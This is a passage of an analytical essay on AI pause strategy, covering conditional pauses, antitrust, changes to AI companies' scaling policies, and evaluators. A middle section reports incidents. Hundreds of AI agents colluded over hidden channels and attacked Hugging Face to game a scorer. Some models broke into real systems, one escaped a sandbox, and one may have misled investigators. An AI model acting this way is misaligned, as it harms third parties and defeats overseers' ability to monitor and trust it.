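Irving defends a conditional pause based on this arithmetic. He complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of stopping alone and acknowledged this deep in the post. Under the plan Irving recommends, a company keeps its people and income while it waits to see whether others follow. It also decides what its pause covers. It might stop only its frontier training runs, or its small-scale capabilities research as well, and can define either in terms of its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, which can come later.

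A credible threat to resume can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If A pauses and B keeps racing, B gets a small head start before A resumes, and ends up with little more than 40. If B stops too, A stays stopped and B gets 100. So B should stop, as long as A would notice cheating quickly and a short head start wouldn't decide the race. A head start of a few weeks may matter much more as AI speeds up AI research, so a conditional pause is safer to try now than at the brink, when Plan C would try it.

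The more rivals a company or country has, the less likely it is that all of them will follow if it stops. If each of four rivals had an 80% chance of following, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would follow would be only about 41%.

#### Is it easier to promise to stop if others do?

A promise to stop if everyone else does looks safer than stopping first. Alexander's first choice is a global pause, and the second is a deal of this kind between the most careful companies. Irving disputes that such a deal would be easier to obtain. Keeping the promise is more complicated than following an order to stop work next Monday, because a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies seldom do that.

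Irving's own plan has a similar problem after the company has paused. The company has to judge whether its rivals' response counts as a pause, while investors press it to decide that it doesn't. But resuming too soon does less harm, because it puts the company roughly back where it started, while companies that each wait for proof about the others before pausing may never pause.

Lifland's plan applies the same approach to a country. The United States would pause, then end the pause if talks with China failed. With a six-month lead, it could give China a month or two to respond, but not the years that arms-control treaties have often taken. So the pause would have to produce some visible Chinese restraint long before anyone signed a treaty.

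#### First moves in the Cold War

Governments have tried stopping first with weapons, with mixed results. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Earlier, in 1985, Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the Americans to do the same, but they kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. That halt was close to Irving's conditional pause, and its failure did only modest harm.

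Biological weapons are a worse precedent for stopping first. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its own programme, which it could do because nobody could inspect its laboratories.

### What would show whether rivals would follow?

The useful evidence about which game the companies are in is how rivals act after someone else has already stopped. Public support for a mutual slowdown doesn't help distinguish the games, because in both tables everyone prefers a mutual stop to a mutual race. Even a chief executive who intended to cheat could sincerely call for a mutual stop.

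The only example so far of one company following another is small. OpenAI decided to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research, so this is weak evidence about whether competitors would join a pause. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research and its decision to delay pretraining from November to January are better tests, because a competitor that matched them would give up some speed. A reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If OpenAI and Google made similar sacrifices, that would be good evidence that the situation is a stag hunt, whereas using the time to get ahead would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

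Such tests would need careful interpretation. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay slows dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so a rival might reasonably ignore it but still follow a real pause. Rivals might also slow down for reasons of their own, as OpenAI did when it suspended training after its agent escaped.

Leaders' beliefs about winning also matter. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the prisoner's dilemma. Altman and Brockman's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it fits the stag hunt, if they mean it. Even in a race that nobody can safely leave, a serious accident could change these beliefs enough that if one company or country stopped, the others would too.

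An American pause would be the best test of how China would respond. Satellite images can show whether Chinese companies are building data centres faster, as they did for Cottier and Bye, but not what the chips inside are being used for.

### Could companies legally stop together?

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the joint pause in Plan C, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. A signed pact would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than separate speeches in favour of the same policy, so companies that signed one could expect similar suits.

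Safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law if AI companies agree to pause together. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. AI companies would have a far better argument if they could show that their product might kill everyone, but few would want to depend on a judge agreeing.

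A company that stops on its own avoids this problem, a practical advantage of Irving's plan that people debating strategy tend to overlook. It would still have to be careful about how it invited others to follow. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told investors, on a call that competitors could hear, that it would stop fighting for market share but would start again if its rival didn't respond in kind. That offer had the same form as a conditional pause. Regulators might well be more lenient about a delay to dangerous AI than about a rise in coupon prices, but a cautious lawyer would want to confirm that before the company made such an offer.

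Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it legally safer to share research or agree on common tests. It would probably help less with an agreement to stop training, which restricts competition much more directly.

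AI companies would run a serious legal risk by agreeing among themselves to stop, but they can jointly ask Congress to stop them all. The Supreme Court has long protected competitors who lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them.

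## Can AI companies' safety work and promises be trusted?

AI companies' reports of their own failures have earned some trust, but their promises to pause have earned much less. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of their models attacking real computer systems. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did, but it withdrew that promise the same year.

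Trust is a crux because incremental plans leave companies with most of the work. Until governments have capable inspectors, a company has to find the danger in its own model, report it to someone who can act, and then stop. The plan works only if all of that happens:

**chance of stopping in time = chance of finding the danger × chance of reporting it × chance of stopping**

If each step has an 80% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence has a 51% chance. At 95% for each step, the sequence has an 86% chance, and if three companies each faced such a danger once, the chance that all three would stop would be 63%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much the plan depends on trusting companies. Someone who thinks companies will usually find a reason to carry on should want governments to enforce a halt, even if their p(doom) is moderate. Alexander's fallback plan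 requires even more trust, because it has companies stop just before they reach superintelligence, when they would lose the most by stopping.

### What did Anthropic promise?

A responsible scaling policy is a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more capable models. The first, from Anthropic (2023), sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophic harm, or showed early signs that it could copy itself without human help. Anthropic would have to secure such a model against theft before training it, and could release it only after expert testers had tried and failed to get its help in causing a catastrophe.

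In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic committed to stop training more capable models or delay their release whenever its safeguards lagged behind, and called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and not to use a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for its own. The policy allowed a looser standard in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

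| Version | Rule on stopping | What became stronger | What became weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Stop training or delay release whenever safeguards lag | – | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Same basic promise | New threshold for automating AI research; Anthropic must argue that a model is well below each threshold | Six months between routine tests instead of three; no fixed safety margin |
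| 2.1, March 2025 | Same basic promise | More detailed thresholds for weapons and AI research | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same basic promise | – | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Must delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Regular risk reports, a public safety roadmap, some outside review | No promise to stop alone |
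| 3.1–3.4, April–July 2026 | Same, but Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Anthropic need not show all regular staff the fully unredacted risk reports |

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic admitted falling short of the first version in small ways. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some other tests. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal and gave itself more time between tests.

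By May 2025 the promise had a significant exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. This nearly reversed the 2023 principle about rivals. The same version relaxed the level 3 security standard the month Anthropic first had to apply it. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risks in question, which may be right, but the timing makes the change harder to trust.

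### Why did Anthropic drop the promise?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It must now delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and no competitor will soon have such a model.
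- Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

The first situation hardly applies, because Anthropic's lead is short and unstable, and a single careless competitor rules out the second. In the current race, the policy would probably not require Anthropic to stop, even if it couldn't show that its newest model was safe.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. The thresholds had proved vague. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models existed by the time they finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research institute, considers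 security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research centre GovAI, find some merit in this candour and prefer an honest policy to commitments that a company won't keep. They also note that outsiders still depend largely on Anthropic's own reports, and fear that rivals will use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

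Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, but rivals and governments can't rely on a promise that a company may withdraw once it looks hard to keep. The fact that competition changed Anthropic's policy matters more to this disagreement than whether Anthropic acted in good faith, because a well-meaning company will face the same pressure again.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), also depends heavily on definitions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. AI that only keeps progress from slowing down doesn't meet the threshold. The acceleration Amodei described in September sounds close to the threshold, but Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer have the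 final say on such assessments in most cases.

### What did OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise?

Both companies adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of Anthropic's, and both later made them depend on what competitors did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 allowed it to release a model only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly.

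Google DeepMind's May 2024 Frontier Safety Framework was looser from the start. If a model approached a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause work or take other precautions, such as more precise tests. The February 2025 version made some measures depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's policy was tested in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. It still planned to release the model broadly, but would at first give only trusted testers its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra came out in September. If those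 limits work, this is a success for incrementalism. A pause advocate would point out that OpenAI decided for itself when it had done enough, while preparing to go public.

### Were these policies "pauses done right"?

In October 2023 Hubinger defended the new responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in the essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. He argued that a six-month pause would end on schedule even if nothing had become safer, while an RSP would specify what had to go wrong for a company to stop work and what it had to fix before resuming. Companies could accept such a rule early, while it required little sacrifice, and governments could later make it compulsory.

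Anthropic's safety policy had some of its intended effects. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea, and California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic also credits the policy with making it build better filters against requests for help with weapons. But its list of the policy's successes doesn't include a pause in training, and the laws require companies to have a plan but don't require them to stop under stated conditions.

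The part of Hubinger's argument about pausing has held up poorly. It depended on clear conditions, and Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had met them. The argument also depended on companies keeping the promise until governments made it law, but Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise before any law replaced it.

An incrementalist can reasonably conclude that conditional pauses need legal force, which is close to what Amodei now proposes. But this concedes a lot to pause advocates, who had warned that voluntary commitments would fail under competitive pressure.

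### What happened inside the companies in 2026?

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible under the rules. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get credit for tasks they couldn't do.

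These agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release. A rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered the prototype.

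Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate case.

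METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Outside testers, including METR (2026), have also found gaps in how companies monitor their own AI agents, and the companies have since fixed some of those gaps.

On 24 November Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping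 a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

"Many" is imprecise, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. But in its response, Anthropic identifies a weakness in release rules. A company can hold a model back from the public and still use it to build the next one. In August, Anthropic had described an unreleased "Model 2" that it was using heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

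### Do the companies deserve credit for disclosing problems?

Critics say AI companies keep building despite warnings. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, two months before the attack. The company either missed this activity or failed to act on it in time. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that executives expressed fear in private but chose more sensible-sounding words for the press (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Another insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

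Defenders can point out that the public knows most of this because the companies disclosed it. OpenAI gave outside investigators over a thousand unredacted records of what its agents had done and invited them back twice when the data proved incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some tests after the summer's incidents. OpenAI also suspended work on its strongest models after the sandbox escape in September. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that even Coxon doesn't think Anthropic is cutting corners on safety now. He fears that competition will eventually push a careful company to take greater risks.

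The disclosures deserve credit, but some are better evidence of candour than others. OpenAI would have found it hard to keep an attack on another company secret. Anthropic's admission that it had not followed the letter of its own policy is stronger evidence, because outsiders would probably never have found out, but the lapse was much less serious. Outsiders also cannot know how many incidents companies have kept secret.

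Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research are the best evidence that a company will give something up for safety without being forced to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress". He hopes competitors will copy such steps, starting a "race to the top".

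But these measures are small sacrifices. The AI Futures Project estimates that they gain only days or weeks, and Anthropic can easily reverse them. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise them over time, but on 2 December its scaling policy was still the July version, which predates both. He also says that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That goes further than anything in the policy, but he and his colleagues would decide whether the condition had been met.

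### What could embedded evaluators establish?

Embedded evaluators could check many of the facts that outsiders now take on trust. They could confirm whether Anthropic had held off pretraining until January, whether researchers were using a new model on its tenth day, and whether the safeguards described in a risk report existed. They could also notice when a company omitted an incident from its public account. Before the outside investigation of the July attack, people believed one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

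Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company they assess. But Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so it has an interest in Anthropic's success even if it owns no shares.

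The Hugging Face investigation shows how outside scrutiny can be limited. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account, although the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. The investigators had six days on site and couldn't run the main model involved.

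Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they sometimes took a while to catch, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. A permanent team would have more time and could follow problems as they arose, but it would also have more to read. As long as companies produce records faster than people can check them, evaluators will have to trust some AI models to assess others.

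For outside evaluators, the terms of access matter as much as the access itself. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of confidential information, but they had to approve any non-public facts METR disclosed. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish a warning, or who expects to lose access after publishing one, can't give the public much assurance.

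Even with ideal access, evaluators could not determine whether a highly capable model was safe, because nobody yet knows how. They also cannot know what a company will do when stopping would cost it billions of dollars. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison have legal powers that METR lacks, but they sometimes fail to use them in time. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023.

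In the earlier example, where each step had an 80% chance, suppose evaluators raised the chance of reporting a known danger to 98%. The chance of stopping in time would rise from 51% to 63%. If a regulator's power to order the company to stop also raised the last step to 95%, the overall chance would reach 74%. Most of the remaining failures would come from dangers that nobody had found.

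## Is more gained by working inside AI companies or by public pressure from outside?

The people best placed to find dangers in an unreleased model work for the company that built it. Incrementalists see that as a good reason for people worried about AI to take jobs there. Pause advocates reply that worried staff make a dangerous business look responsible and often help it move faster.

People inside AI companies have changed how those companies train and test models, but they have rarely persuaded one to slow down much. Public pressure is more likely to produce laws that bind every company, although campaigners have little control over the content of those laws. The two approaches compete for people and money, but each makes the other more effective.

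### How could one careful company change the rest?

Amodei calls his answer the "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei describes a process with roughly four steps:

1. A company builds AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, which other companies can then use.
2. Its responsible practices attract talented people.
3. Rivals that want the same people adopt the practices. Customers and journalists sometimes push them in the same direction.
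4. The company's published analyses of risk help society oversee the whole industry.

Amodei tries to bring about the third step himself by asking recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, since top AI researchers are scarce and companies compete fiercely for them. But Amodei is not a neutral source, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Recruits may also credit a responsible practice when pay mattered just as much to their choice.

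Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI, where he co-led work on aligning superintelligence, is a less encouraging case. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Losing a senior researcher to a rival should worry a company, yet OpenAI broke up his team.

Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If it works nearly as well from second or third place, a careful company should stay behind the leader. Anthropic is now at or near the front, where it has the most influence but also does the most to speed up AI development.

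Whether Anthropic has made the world safer depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either. In 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI then started one by releasing ChatGPT that November. The episode supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has given up commercial advantage for its mission, but it also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve.

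Critics hold Amodei partly responsible for the AI race because he helped lead OpenAI's work on scaling up language models before he co-founded Anthropic. His defenders can say that somebody else would soon have done the same. That may be true, but they then have to ask whether somebody else would also soon have introduced Anthropic's safety practices.

### Would good practices have spread anyway?

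Training with human feedback is probably the safety technique that has spread furthest. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, Leike and Christiano, showed that people could teach a system a task by repeatedly choosing the better of two attempts. Every major AI company now uses some later version of the method. It would almost certainly have spread even if nobody had cared about safety, because it makes models far more useful. It also helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT, and so helped start the race between AI companies.

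Responsible scaling policies are a better example for Amodei, because they offered companies no such commercial benefit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted their own. But Anthropic had developed its policy with help from the evaluation group now called METR, and the British government had asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised governments to publish such policies. So the companies would probably have published safety policies without Anthropic's example, though perhaps vaguer ones.

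Weaker standards can spread in the same way, as the three companies' exceptions for careless rivals did.

The most recent example of a race to the top is OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators. Nobody had forced either company to admit evaluators, but OpenAI acted while the public was unusually alarmed about AI, so it is hard to tell whether it was competing for recruits, reassuring politicians or responding to its own worries about its agents. The race to the top may work best when people outside the companies are paying attention.

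### What do worried employees give the companies?

During the 2023 debate, Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argued for public pressure in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*. People worried about AI already had a strong "inside game", in which experts quietly persuade companies and officials, but Elmore thought they were neglecting the "outside game" of organising the public. Elmore also thought a pause was a good public demand because people can support it without understanding how the technology works. Elmore presented the two games as complementary.

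Some pause advocates go further and want worried people to leave the companies. A respected safety team helps a company recruit, and its lobbyists can cite the team when a legislator asks whether the company can be trusted. Safety staff may also improve the product, as they did with training from human feedback.

Jobs and shares can distort people's judgement too. Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at nearly $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). At that valuation, an employee with 0.001% of the company would hold shares worth nearly $20 million. Most people would find it harder to conclude that their employer should stop if that conclusion might cost them that much.

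Money doesn't seem to have made these employees complacent about the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and senior staff usually own the most shares. Any bias is more likely to affect what they decide to do about the danger, because someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone can still easily find reasons why their own job makes that less likely.

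One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an essay on the split between the camps, listed ten biases that could draw people towards work inside the AI race, and guessed that wanting to feel important and in control mattered more than money. The list also included not wanting to look weird in front of friends and being unable to do nothing. But the commenter had also met people who understood every step of the argument that alignment is very hard and sincerely weren't convinced. Campaigners have biases too, since their income and standing may depend on the danger being severe.

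The case for leaving an AI company depends a lot on the job. The company slows down a little when it loses someone who makes models more capable, but if it loses someone who checks those models for signs of deception, it may move just as fast and be less likely to detect deception.

#### How much power do employees have?

Employees of AI companies have more power than they usually exercise. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, over 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They were defending a chief executive rather than a safety policy, and many were about to sell shares at a high price. Still, the episode shows that employees can overrule a board if nearly all of them agree.

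Pressure from staff has also changed what a company works on. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Other contractors continued the work. Employees can therefore stop work at one company without stopping it across the industry, and a unilateral pause has the same problem.

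The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to act and didn't threaten their employers. More than 1,300 people had signed by September, according to Nolan. On 28 August, a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter evidently didn't prevent that, and nobody knows whether a threat to resign would have.

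### What did Jacob Coxon's resignation change?

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and, since July, at Anthropic. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes seriously enough, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

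The calls for a slowdown are easy to credit to Coxon because several came within days of his posts. But the order of events shows that he joined a movement that was already under way:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies ask for tools to pace AI development |
| Late July to August | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models attacked real computer systems |
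| 6 September | Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, urges the industry to slow down |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger publicly agrees with him |
| By 10 September | Senator Ted Cruz calls the risk "scary as hell" |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 13 September | Amodei says he agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees |

SiliconANGLE reports that Pachocki made the appeal on the Sunday before the resignation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Pachocki also expected developers to slow down voluntarily, and that Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence. Altman had also warned days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase, according to Axios.

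Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause Amodei's essay. Amodei published it only four days later, which left little time to prepare its three-step plan and new commitment to outside evaluators. He attributes his change of mind to faster AI progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents, not to Coxon. The resignation could have led him to publish sooner, but nobody has shown that it did.

Coxon can take more credit for getting other insiders to speak. Hubinger gave his estimate of extinction risk in a direct reply to Coxon, and added that Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Cruz's remark was also a response to the posts, and so was Amodei's comment to CNN, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

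Paddo finds that comment hollow because Amodei accepted Coxon's diagnosis and then published a plan to keep building. This fairly describes their disagreement but doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. Someone who thinks a pause is infeasible and careful development can work will also choose to keep building, even if they are as frightened as Coxon.

#### Why did this warning spread when others had not?

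By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Leike's similar warning in 2024 had about 6 million, and one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about 1 million. Paddo thinks Coxon's post drew more views because senior people still at the companies confirmed what Coxon said. A departing employee's claim is much harder to dismiss when the head of alignment science at the same company agrees.

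Lichtenberg (2026) emphasises timing in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March, so Coxon was addressing a public that already distrusted the industry. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show that Coxon was more likely to be right than Leike. The replies from Hubinger and Marks are better evidence because both men had direct knowledge of the work.

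Most Americans were worried before they had heard of Coxon. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults polled by YouGov said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Three weeks after the resignation, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The increase may not be real, because people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely. But politicians probably did start paying more attention to a fear that many voters already had.

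### Does public pressure make AI safer?

In 2023, some people in AI safety objected that public pressure teaches companies to look safe instead of being safe. Voters can't inspect a training run, so a company can satisfy them with reassuring documents and a filter that stops its chatbot from saying anything offensive, and it gets no extra praise for working on the harder problems. Anthropic's official response to Coxon illustrates the problem. The company told CBS that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards, which may well be true but doesn't answer his complaint that even the most careful company is taking a reckless gamble.

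Grace thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous. That seems right on this objection, because companies want to look safe whether or not anyone is campaigning. Campaigners can also ask for measures that are hard to fake. A law with real inspections, for example, would make it much harder for a company to look safe without being safe. Legislators are more likely to pass such a law if voters want it, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

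The greater risk is that public pressure will lead governments to regulate the wrong thing. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said the poll showed Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A government could satisfy those voters by punishing fraud and deepfakes while companies automated AI research without limits.

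The campaign against data centres shows that public pressure can be powerful but blunt. Lichtenberg reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Few voluntary safety measures have probably cost the industry as much. But a blocked data centre might have served hospitals as easily as trained a dangerous model, and developers can build elsewhere.

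### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

Incrementalists often worry that calls for a total stop make everyone concerned about AI look extreme. Pause advocates hope that calling for a ban on superintelligence will make milder measures, such as a 60-day waiting period, look moderate. Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates the radical flank effect, and it can help or hurt the moderates.

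In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group can increase support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group. The researchers varied how radical the second group was but always described the moderate group in the same way.

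Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The contrast made the moderates seem less radical, so participants identified with them more. Radical demands did not have this effect.

The experiments give pause advocates little reason to expect that a more radical demand will by itself make moderate proposals more popular. This is a problem for them because a halt is a radical demand, and most people calling for one use ordinary tactics such as petitions, lobbying and legal protests. The experiments also give incrementalists little reason to fear that a more radical demand will reduce support for moderates.

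Across six experiments in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that people were less supportive of movements that used radical tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. So radical groups may lose support while their moderate allies gain it.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. The researchers couldn't randomly choose who heard about the protest, so something else might explain part of the link.

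None of these studies measured how legislators and company executives react, which matters most in the AI debate. A senator might use a proposed ban as cover for voting for an audit law, or as an excuse to dismiss both. The "moderates" in this debate also include the chief executives of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the public may not warm to them as it does to an environmental charity.

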